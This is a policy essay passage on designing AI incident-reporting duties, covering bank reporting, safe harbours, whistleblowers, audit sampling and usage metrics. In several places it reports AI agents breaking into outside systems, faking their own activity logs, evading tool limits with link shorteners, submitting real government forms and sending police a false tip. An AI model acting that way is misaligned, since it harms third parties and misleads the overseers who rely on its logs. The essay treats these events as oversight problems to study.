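Bank reporting is a severe test of the objection that a broad reporting duty would flood the regulator. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, received about 4.6 million from banks and other financial firms in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 12,600 a day.

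In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, published a survey of 19 of them. They had filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement.

The economist Előd Takáts explained how this can happen in "A Theory of 'Crying Wolf'", published in the *Journal of Law, Economics, & Organization* in 2011. Banks know more than the government about which transactions look odd. The government fines a bank that fails to report money laundering but does not fine one that files a needless report. As fines rise, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that they barely suspect, until investigators learn little from each report.

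A simplified version of the argument needs only one formula. A bank files when the expected fine for staying silent exceeds the cost of filing:

chance that the transaction is criminal × fine > cost of filing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank sees 10,000 unusual transactions and that reporting each one costs $200. The bank thinks 100 of them have a 50% chance of being criminal, 900 have a 5% chance and 9,000 have a 0.5% chance. It expects the government to discover every crime it fails to report. The police have time to investigate 100 reports, and they choose at random because the reports look alike.

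| Fine per missed crime | Bank files if the chance exceeds | Reports | Crimes among them | Crimes the police find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $20,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 95 | about 10 |
| $200,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 140 | 1 or 2 |

The highest fine produces the most complete reporting but the fewest solved crimes. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $1,800 would raise the cost of filing a report to $2,000, and a bank facing the $20,000 fine would again report only the 100 most suspicious transactions.

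In the model, investigators learn nothing from a report except that the bank filed it. Real reports include a description, so investigators can rank them. They can also search the archive for someone they already suspect, and a larger archive is better for this. GAO estimated in 2020 that 72% of investigators at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports, a category that also includes routine reports of large cash transactions. The 4% figure leaves out this kind of use, since an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank, and the banks that supplied the figure want to file less. Bank reports are therefore useful, but most do not seem to start an investigation.

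In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators tried to reduce defensive filing. They said banks need not file merely because a customer's transactions are close to the $10,000 level at which banks must report cash, and need not document each decision not to file. But the guidance did not change the fines or the $5,000 threshold, which dates from 1996 and has lost about half its value to inflation.

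Reports of AI near misses need not flood the regulator in the same way, because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas thousands of banks process transactions all day. If ten developers each reported 80 losses of control in a year, close to the total OpenAI gave California, the regulator would receive 800 reports, about 15 a week. Blocked requests, however, could run to millions. The risk of flooding is therefore a good reason not to require a report of every blocked request, but a poor argument against requiring one for every escape.

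### Who has to report

California, New York and the EU decide which companies must report based on the computing power used to train their models, although EU regulators can also designate other models. Computing power is easy to check, and it identifies the companies likely to encounter new dangers first. But many incidents depend on how someone other than the developer uses a model, which computing power doesn't measure.

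Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the computing threshold in New York's law leaves out important systems. One gap is AI agents, which a company can build on a model that someone else trained. Another is models with openly available weights, because developers can't observe what happens once people run the models on their own machines. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that public models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang would consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate, and they would extend reporting along the whole chain from developer to user.

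Their criteria describe the risk better, but they are harder to apply. A company knows whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations, but independence has no unit of measurement. A drafter could use plain facts instead, such as whether an agent can spend money, run code on other people's computers or send messages without a person's approval, and set a minimum number of users. No list will make a criminal who releases a worm report it, so those reports would have to come from victims. A 2022 federal law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours.

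California fines only developers above a revenue threshold, so a small company that trains a very large model can ignore the reporting duty without being fined. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July 2026, has a computing threshold for incident reporting but no revenue threshold, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. That seems right for the most serious events, since a stolen model is just as dangerous when its owner has little revenue.

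In the Stanford HAI policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), Gailmard and colleagues propose also taking reports from the companies and people who use general-purpose models. They argue that testing before release can't predict how a model will behave in every setting, and that a firm that adapts a model may unintentionally weaken its safety features. They compare the situation with social media, where nobody had to monitor harms systematically and governments reacted only after a crisis. But they would make reporting mandatory only for the core developers, and only for severe events, while everyone else would report voluntarily. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a similar mixture of mandatory and voluntary reporting and adds a channel for the public.

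Regulators may learn little from voluntary user reports. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. People also tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a public authority. If a chatbot is built on another company's model, the business that runs the chatbot will usually hear about problems first.

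One compromise would be to follow the medical-device rules, under which hospitals report to manufacturers as well as to the FDA. An AI law could require a business that runs an AI service to tell the model's developer about any death, serious injury or break-in, and to tell the regulator directly if it uses an open model. This would burden thousands of small firms, but only in the rare cases when such an event occurs. The regulator would also need to know who these firms are. The EEOC's list of employers omitted about a third of those that should have filed pay data, and a list of businesses using AI would be harder to compile. NHTSA avoided this problem by naming each company that has to report, which would work for large agent services but not for every small business with a chatbot.

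Some overlap between reporters is useful. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the aviation authority's records. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute, and some of their reports add details about collisions already on file.

### A drafting procedure

1. Write a narrow, urgent trigger as a list of named events. For a frontier developer this might include a death or serious injury, the theft of a model's weights, an agent entering someone else's system without permission, and an agent leaving its test environment. The filer should not have to show that the event increased the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena suggest a bare notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency.

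2. Write a wider, slower trigger for other near misses and breaches of safety limits. The company could list these every three months in a few lines each, and give only totals for blocked requests. It should group events that share a cause and move the group to the urgent list if the combined harm is large enough.

3. Fix the fields. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose a standard set of contents for mandatory reports that would also guide voluntary ones and those from the public. For AI, the form should at least ask for the date of the event, the date the company noticed it, who noticed, the model and version, whether the model was public, which safety limit failed, and whether anything similar had happened before. One open question at the end leaves room for a harm that nobody foresaw.

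4. Try the draft on invented and real events before it becomes law. Under this one, the hospital stay and the escape go on the urgent list, the blocked request becomes part of a total, and the tax error appears only if such errors pass the limit or add up to a large loss. If two lawyers reach different answers about the same event, the wording needs work.

5. Set a review date, perhaps two years after the duty begins, and give the regulator power to adjust the triggers within limits. Gailmard and colleagues mention sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless someone renews it, as another way to keep it current. An expiry date would have ended the apprenticeship form that stayed on the books for 45 years after anyone last filed it. But it can also end a useful duty through neglect, so a compulsory review with published reasons seems safer. The review should compare the number of reports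 under each trigger with the number that led to any action, and raise any threshold stated in dollars in line with inflation.

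## Getting reports filed, and filed truthfully

Even a well-drafted trigger produces no report if the developer never notices the event or keeps quiet about it. Fines can discourage silence, but they can't make a developer report something it doesn't know about, so a reporting duty depends on what the developer records.

### What a developer has to be able to see

After OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests. It found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic came across a batch that its search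 had missed, which included a fourth break-in from January.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Anthropic's own model, Claude, then looked more closely at the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan had picked out. The search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious.

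Anthropic could find all four only because it had kept the transcripts and could review them later. The January break-in came to light about seven months afterward, so a developer that deleted its test records after six months would have had no record of it. A year seems a sensible minimum for keeping test records.

GovAI recommends that reporting laws specify which data frontier developers must preserve. For an agent, a useful record would include its instructions, the commands it ran, the outside systems it connected to, the model version and any approval a person gave. Keeping records of internal tests raises few privacy problems. To protect customers' privacy, a rule could let developers delete their conversations sooner, unless the conversations relate to a known incident.

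The agents must also be unable to alter the records, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on this. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the agencies recommend that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and look for the root cause.

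GovAI also wants more reliable attribution, meaning that an action can be traced to a particular agent. Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in, but the public learned whose it was only when OpenAI came forward five days later. A developer could route its agents' internet traffic through a gateway that records which agent made each connection, and investigators could then compare a victim's records with the gateway's. The gateway would miss agents that had escaped to someone else's computer and agents that criminals run on open models.

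Logs are little use if nobody looks at them in time. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in the system that a leading developer used to monitor its own agents. In July of that year, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew, so a deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, would not have prevented it. A law could fix this by requiring developers to search their records every month and by starting the deadline when a reasonable search would have found the event.

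### When silence costs less than reporting

Suppose the company does know. If it cares only about money, it will report when

cost of reporting < chance of being caught × penalty for silence

The cost of reporting includes legal fees, lost customers and any lawsuits the report helps to start. As Hoefer points out, a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. This information would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it would help anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

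SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million, the company would save $19 million by staying silent, even if officials were certain to find out. The $20 million is invented, as are the other figures in this table.

| Fine for silence | Chance of being caught | Expected penalty | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
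| $1 million | 100% | $1 million | $20 million | Silence |
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million | $20 million | Silence |
| $100 million | 25% | $25 million | $20 million | Report |
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million | $8 million, with a safe harbour | Report |

A government can encourage companies to report by raising the fine for not reporting, raising the chance of discovery or lowering the cost of reporting. The EU's maximum fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, gives companies a much stronger incentive to report than California's. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, it would be €600 million, so a 4% chance of paying it would outweigh a reporting cost of €20 million.

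The formula leaves out other risks of hiding an incident. Being caught usually damages a company's reputation more than disclosing the incident would, and it can bring other lawsuits, as California's case against OpenAI under older laws illustrates. Investors can also sue publicly traded companies for hiding bad news. Many employees may know about an incident, and one of them may talk. These risks probably explain why developers have disclosed more than one would expect from SB 53's fines alone.

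But some legal risks are smaller than they look. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that the main American computer-crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access. When an AI agent acts without instructions, prosecutors may struggle to identify anyone who did.

Companies can also report late or vaguely instead of staying silent. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.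 A law that punishes companies only for failing to report at all does little to prevent such delays.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal promise of reduced penalties for those who report promptly and honestly. Aviation has the best-known example. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

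The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports the following year. FAA rules prevent the agency from using a report as evidence. If the FAA proves an unintentional violation from other evidence, a pilot who reported it within ten days can still avoid a fine or suspension. This protection from penalties does not cover accidents or crimes, or pilots who have had another proven violation in the past five years. NASA returns a dated slip as proof of filing.

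The two million reports NASA has received show that people will admit mistakes when they trust that they will be protected. This is weaker evidence about AI developers. A pilot is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of others once NASA removes the name, whereas anyone in the industry could probably guess which of ten frontier developers had filed a report. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, which gives them a personal reason to report. And we can't tell from the total how many mistakes pilots never reported.

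Environmental law offers a closer comparison because its safe harbour is for companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives part of the fine for a company that finds a violation, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reported in 2008 that facilities were more likely to come forward if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. In 2011 they found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance. Better-run companies may have been more willing to disclose, so we can't credit the programme with all of the improvement. Still, the 2008 result suggests that a safe harbour works best when companies also expect inspectors.

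GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for AI developers. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software company Emergent. This would remove only part of the legal risk of reporting, because a federal agency's restraint doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI within weeks of its disclosure.

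A safe harbour can also protect misconduct. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory crack inspections on 46 Boeing 737s, which had made nearly 60,000 flights without them. It did so under an FAA programme that lets airlines avoid fines if they disclose and correct their own violations. But an FAA supervisor let Southwest keep flying the planes, and they made more than 1,400 further flights before it had inspected them all. Two FAA inspectors reported this to Congress. The FAA then proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

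The programme's conditions should have excluded an airline that was still breaking the rule, but the official who applied them was too close to the company. Someone outside the office that deals with an AI developer every day should decide whether the developer qualifies for protection. The developer should lose that protection if it conceals something, repeats the violation or comes forward only after officials or journalists have started asking. Victims should still be able to sue, since they never agreed to give up compensation.

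Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that leniency need not weaken deterrence. In the table's second row, a company that stays silent faces a 10% chance of a $100 million fine, or $10 million on average. If the fine for confessing is slightly below that average, say $9 million, confessing is cheaper than staying silent, and a violation is still almost as expensive as before. The regulator also saves the cost of an investigation. On this reasoning, a safe harbour should normally be a discount instead of an amnesty. But the calculation counts only fines. If confessing also costs the company $20 million in lost business, a $1 million saving won't persuade it to confess.

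### Bigger fines and employees who speak up

Raising fines is the simplest remedy. Its main danger is over-reporting, as happened with banks, though that is less of a worry with only a few frontier developers. Higher fines also do little if developers don't expect to be caught.

Employees can raise the chance of discovery. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In about four out of five cases where the employee's name became known, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many employees kept quiet.

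The news outlet CalMatters reports that SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an agent's strange internet traffic might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected legal violations. Losing control of an agent is not clearly a violation if nobody dies. A better rule would protect anyone at the company, including contractors, who reports an event on the list of triggers.

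People outside a company sometimes learn of a problem before the company does. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use its models for work outside their assignments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out.

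Rewards might lead more employees to report. Dyck and colleagues found that employees were more likely to expose fraud when the law offered them a share of the money recovered. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The same percentages of SB 53's maximum fine would give an engineer between $100,000 and $300,000 per violation for risking a well-paid career.

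### Checking reports and estimating the missing ones

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach, which relies on companies to disclose what they know and lets the government verify it. Verification requires evidence the company did not choose. Video revealed what Cruise had left out of its report, and an AI regulator could ask for logs for the same purpose.

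A regulator doesn't need to check every report. Suppose a company files 40 reports and four of them leave out something important. If an official picks ten at random and compares them with the underlying logs, the official has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. The company doesn't know which ten the official will pick, so it has a reason to make all 40 accurate.

Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's notification about the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation. The notification therefore led to further questions, although the attack was already public by then.

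Some false reports are honest mistakes. The Next Web's article describes an Anthropic safety report that corrected an earlier one. A law should require corrections and treat prompt ones leniently, or companies will have a reason to leave their errors uncorrected.

Missing reports are harder to check than false ones, but an official can estimate how many are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. The same method, called capture–recapture, works with two lists of incidents. Suppose a company reports 40 events in a year, an independent source such as a register of victims' complaints lists 30, and 12 appear in both.

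The company reported 12 of the source's 30 events, or 40%. If it reported all events at that rate, its 40 reports are 40% of the total, so

total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different events between them, which leaves about 42 that neither recorded. Because only 12 events appear on both lists, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from roughly 65 to 130.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so the company is no more likely to report an event that the other source has. This is often false, because severe events tend to appear on both lists and minor ones on neither, as in this invented case with 200 events.

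| Events | True number | Company reports | Source lists | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 14 | 14 | about 10 |
| Minor | 180 | 26 | 16 | about 2 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 30 | about 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100, half the true number. Separate estimates for severe and minor events would add up to close to 200, though only two minor events appear on both lists, which is too few to rely on. If the lists tend to include the same events, the estimate is too low, and an official can treat it as a rough minimum.

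The estimate is instead too high when incidents on one list are less likely to appear on the other. This happens if journalists look for incidents that companies have hidden, or if a company doesn't bother to report what is already in the news. Missed matches also shrink the overlap and raise the estimate. If the official twice fails to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same event, the overlap falls to ten and the estimate rises to 120.

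Leslie Boden and Al Ozonoff used this method in 2008 on workplace injuries in several American states. They compared a government survey of employers with workers' compensation claims and estimated that both missed many injuries. The method would not work on OpenAI's figures, because the company was the source of both the 27 incidents it disclosed and the total of more than 80 it gave California. A regulator would need a second, independent source, such as reports from companies that agents have attacked.

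### New York City's hiring law

New York City relies on employers to decide whether its Local Law 144 applies to them, and barely checks. Since July 2023 the law has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly audit for racial and gender bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Employers post the results on their own websites and file nothing with the city, but the law's weaknesses would be just as serious in a duty to report to a regulator.

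For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found 18 audits (5%) and 13 notices (3%). The employers without audits did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces a person's decision, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could use the same software and only one would have to publish.

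Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing had no covered tool or failed to comply. If a quarter of the 391 employers used covered tools, about 98 should have published, and fewer than one in five of those did. If 5% used them, about 20 should have published, and nearly all did. *Null Compliance* coined the term in its title for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

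Employers had a stronger incentive to stay silent than to publish. The penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published audit could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case, and no safe harbour offset that risk. In nearly all the published audits, every group passed at more than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. American regulators usually start to suspect discrimination below that level. The tools may have been mostly fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason not to publish them.

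The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. When auditors made test complaints to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

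The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but when the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 had published audits, so neither review could show anything about employers that had not.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It said that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it had mostly waited for complaints and its own helpline was losing them. *Null Compliance* argued that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

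Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new division for research and analytics, and that its interests include automated employment decisions. The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reports that the comptroller has criticised it for relying on agencies to say which AI tools they use.

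Compliance would be easier to check if the law required every employer above a certain size to state each year whether it uses software to rank or reject applicants and, if so, why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. Failing to file would then be a violation, and officials could compare the statements with software vendors' customer lists. Frontier developers could similarly file a signed quarterly statement that they had searched their records and found no reportable events. NHTSA stopped asking companies for reports of crash-free months to save them work, but with perhaps ten frontier developers the burden would be tiny.

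### What Anthropic reported voluntarily

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on actions its models had taken without being asked. No law with a penalty appears to have required the report, and under California's reading of SB 53 none of the events would have come close to the threshold.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the events into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool.

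According to Hoefer, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It sent 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a department official as saying that staff had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised any systems.

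This is far more than most employers disclosed under New York City's law, and it covers minor events, which a narrow reporting duty would miss. But Anthropic chose what to include. It gave few details and named none of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the real-world effects minimal, and readers can't check that or tell how many similar events it left out. Its reasons for publishing may not apply to other companies. Anthropic presents itself as a cautious developer, and it filed to sell shares to the public later that month.

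The Super Intelligence Force responded by calling the use of government systems "unauthorized and fraudulent" and announcing that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately. It said this was "not optional" but, as Curi and colleagues note, did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to comply. A developer that had found similar events and kept quiet would have seen a competitor rebuked after coming forward and no stated penalty for staying silent.

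After OpenAI's disclosure, officials could have made discovery more likely by asking every other frontier developer to search its records for the same four kinds of behaviour and sign its answer. Anthropic's search after the disclosure suggests that such searches would find cases.

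## Reporting how AI systems are used

An incident count is hard to interpret unless readers also know how much the systems were used. Anthropic initially found three break-ins among its 141,000 cybersecurity tests, or roughly 21 per million. OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, but there is no public count of those tests, so outsiders can't tell whether its agents escape at a higher rate than Anthropic's or whether OpenAI runs more agents.

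### Rates, and what to divide by

In an invented example, system A has 30 incidents in a year and system B has 10. We can't tell which has the higher incident rate without knowing how many tasks each performed.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 30 | 10 |
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 3 | 10 |
| Average length of a task | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
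| Agent hours | 1 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 30 | 10 |

B's rate per task is more than three times A's. But B's tasks are ten times as long, so its rate per hour is a third of A's. The rate per task is more useful for a harm that can happen once in each task, such as an error in a final payment, while the rate per hour is more useful for a harm that can happen at any moment while an agent runs unattended. A regulator should ask for both, especially if agents are taking on longer tasks.

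Dividing incidents by use doesn't correct for under-reporting. If A's developer reported only a quarter of its incidents and B's reported all of them, A's true rate would be 12 per million tasks, and A would be more dangerous than B on either measure.

Tesla reported that in the third quarter of 2025 its cars had one crash for every 6.36 million miles with driver assistance on, and one for every 993,000 miles without it. But people use driver assistance mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile with or without it, so much of the gap may come from the difference in roads.

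In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo made a fairer comparison, between the company's driverless cars and human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury over 56.7 million driverless miles. That is too few miles to compare deaths, because at the 2023 US rate of about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, fewer than one death would be expected over that distance.

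Both rates must also count the same kind of crash. Teoh and colleagues estimated that at most 22% of robotaxi crashes merit a call to the police. If so, comparing all reported robotaxi crashes with the human crashes in police records could make robotaxis look more than four times as dangerous as they are.

### What a usage report should contain

Each item in a usage report should help an official to answer a question.

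| Item | What the developer would file | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Tasks and agent hours for each model version | Is the incident rate rising, and with which version? |
| Sectors | Estimated share of use in health, finance, law, government and so on | Which other regulators need to know about a fault? |
| Autonomy | Share of tasks in which no person approves the agent's actions, and whether it can spend money, send messages or run code elsewhere | How much damage could an agent do before anyone noticed? |
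| Internal use | Agent hours inside the company, including on unreleased models, and the share that it monitors | How much risk arises before release? |
| Blocked misuse | Requests blocked, by type, with an estimate of how many got through | Are the safeguards working? |

Reporting rules should leave out user satisfaction, the number of registered accounts and the number of words a model has written. These figures are easy to collect but seem to be of little use to officials.

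Autonomy is the hardest item to define. The best template is probably the mortgage form's field for the underwriting software's recommendation, where lenders report a fact about each decision rather than judge how automated they are.

Blocked misuse is the easiest item to misread. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy reports that Meta took 66.6 million actions against nudity and sexual content in one quarter of late 2024, about twice as many as in the quarter before. Users may have posted more of it, Meta may have become better at catching it, or Meta may have started removing innocent posts. Appeals stayed level but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that wrongful removals were at least part of the rise. But many people never appeal, so the figures can't show how large a part.

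Davy argues for measures that require a person to judge a sample of decisions. Precision is the share of blocked items that deserved blocking, and recall is the share of bad items that the system caught. In an invented example, an AI developer's filter blocks 9,000 requests in a month, and reviewers find that 6,000 were dangerous, a precision of 67%. The reviewers then check 100,000 of the 100 million requests that the filter let through and find two dangerous ones. That suggests the filter missed about 2,000 dangerous requests, so it caught 6,000 of about 8,000, a recall of about 75%.

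Two is too few for a precise estimate, however. By chance alone, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 240 to 7,200, which puts recall between 45% and 96%. Developers would need much larger samples, or samples weighted towards suspicious requests, to measure rare misuse well.

### Duties that already exist

California comes closest to asking about internal use. A provision of SB 53, quoted on the Cal OES website, requires large frontier developers to send the office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The provision calls for conclusions about risk but doesn't require any figures, such as the number of agents the company runs or measures of what they can do, so an official who reads that the risk is low will often have nothing to check this against.

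President Biden's executive order of October 2023 briefly required developers to report on the training of models that used more than 10²⁶ operations, on who held the models' weights and on the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly and to cover very large computing clusters. It expected the rule to apply to no more than about 15 companies. The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if finalized, the rule would have revealed little about how people used models, because it mostly concerned how companies built and tested them.

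Under the EU's AI Act, providers must register each high-risk system in an EU database, and public bodies must register their use of these systems. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how the systems perform after sale. The register will show which systems exist and what they are for, but not how many decisions they make. The performance data stay with the provider unless an authority asks for them. The EU has postponed both duties, along with other rules for high-risk systems.

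Europe's clearest requirement to report usage comes from another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services. Platforms, except those run by small firms, must publish their average monthly number of EU users every six months, and the European Commission says these figures are key to deciding which services face stricter oversight. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, puts the threshold at 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. OpenAI reported 41.3 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million for the next six. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which makes it subject to the stricter oversight.

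This usage report had a definite result, though it took most of a year. Reporting also gives a company near the threshold a reason to undercount usage, while a company whose incident rate was under scrutiny would have a reason to overcount it.

The published counts are not very reliable either. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The figure was 65% above the largest plausible total, even when that total included businesses and foreign tourists.

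### Europe's database of moderation decisions

The DSA also created the largest record of automated decisions about people. Whenever an online platform removes a post, hides a product or suspends an account in the EU, it must explain the decision to the user and send a copy of the explanation, without the content, to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts 3.7 billion records from 365 platforms in six months, more than 20 million a day, and classifies 42% of the decisions as fully automated. Many of the records concern product listings. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a site that recalculates the totals, Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of listings in some months.

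Unlike the mortgage filings, the database lists only the posts a platform restricted, not those it checked and left alone, so the records alone can't show what share of checked posts were restricted. Dividing by users helps little. Trujillo and colleagues calculated that Pinterest filed about two records per monthly user in the second half of 2025, TikTok 0.95 and X 0.003. Pinterest users are unlikely to break the rules 600 times as often as X users, and part of the gap comes from X filing records only for illegal content, which leaves out its much more common enforcement of its own rules.

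Platforms also publish summary reports on the same decisions, which gives outsiders a rare chance to check one filing against another. Trujillo and colleagues made this comparison for 630 million records from the eight largest social media platforms. The table shows actions that four of the platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

| Platform | Actions in its own report | Records in the database |
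|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 172 million | 184 million |
| TikTok | 259 million | 169 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 30 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 21 million | None |

Facebook's two figures roughly agree, so consistent filing is possible. YouTube's differ by a factor of more than 170.

The automation fields are among the least reliable. Platforms must state whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but marked no database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because X made the decisions on the day the content appeared. The 42% headline figure is therefore hard to interpret, and for social media it is probably too low.

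*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the database could reveal a change in behaviour, using 1.58 billion records from the eight months around the European Parliament election of June 2024. Platforms had told the Commission that they were taking special measures for the election, but the records showed almost no sign of them. The exception was a burst of action by LinkedIn in September against comments containing election misinformation, which the researchers could identify only because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category for those records.

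Most records were vaguer. Every platform filled in the required fields, but TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn never used the optional ones. About 41% of records gave a catch-all reason, only slightly below the 43% in the database's first months. About 12,000 of TikTok's records showed a post being moderated before it was published, an error that a simple automatic check would have caught.

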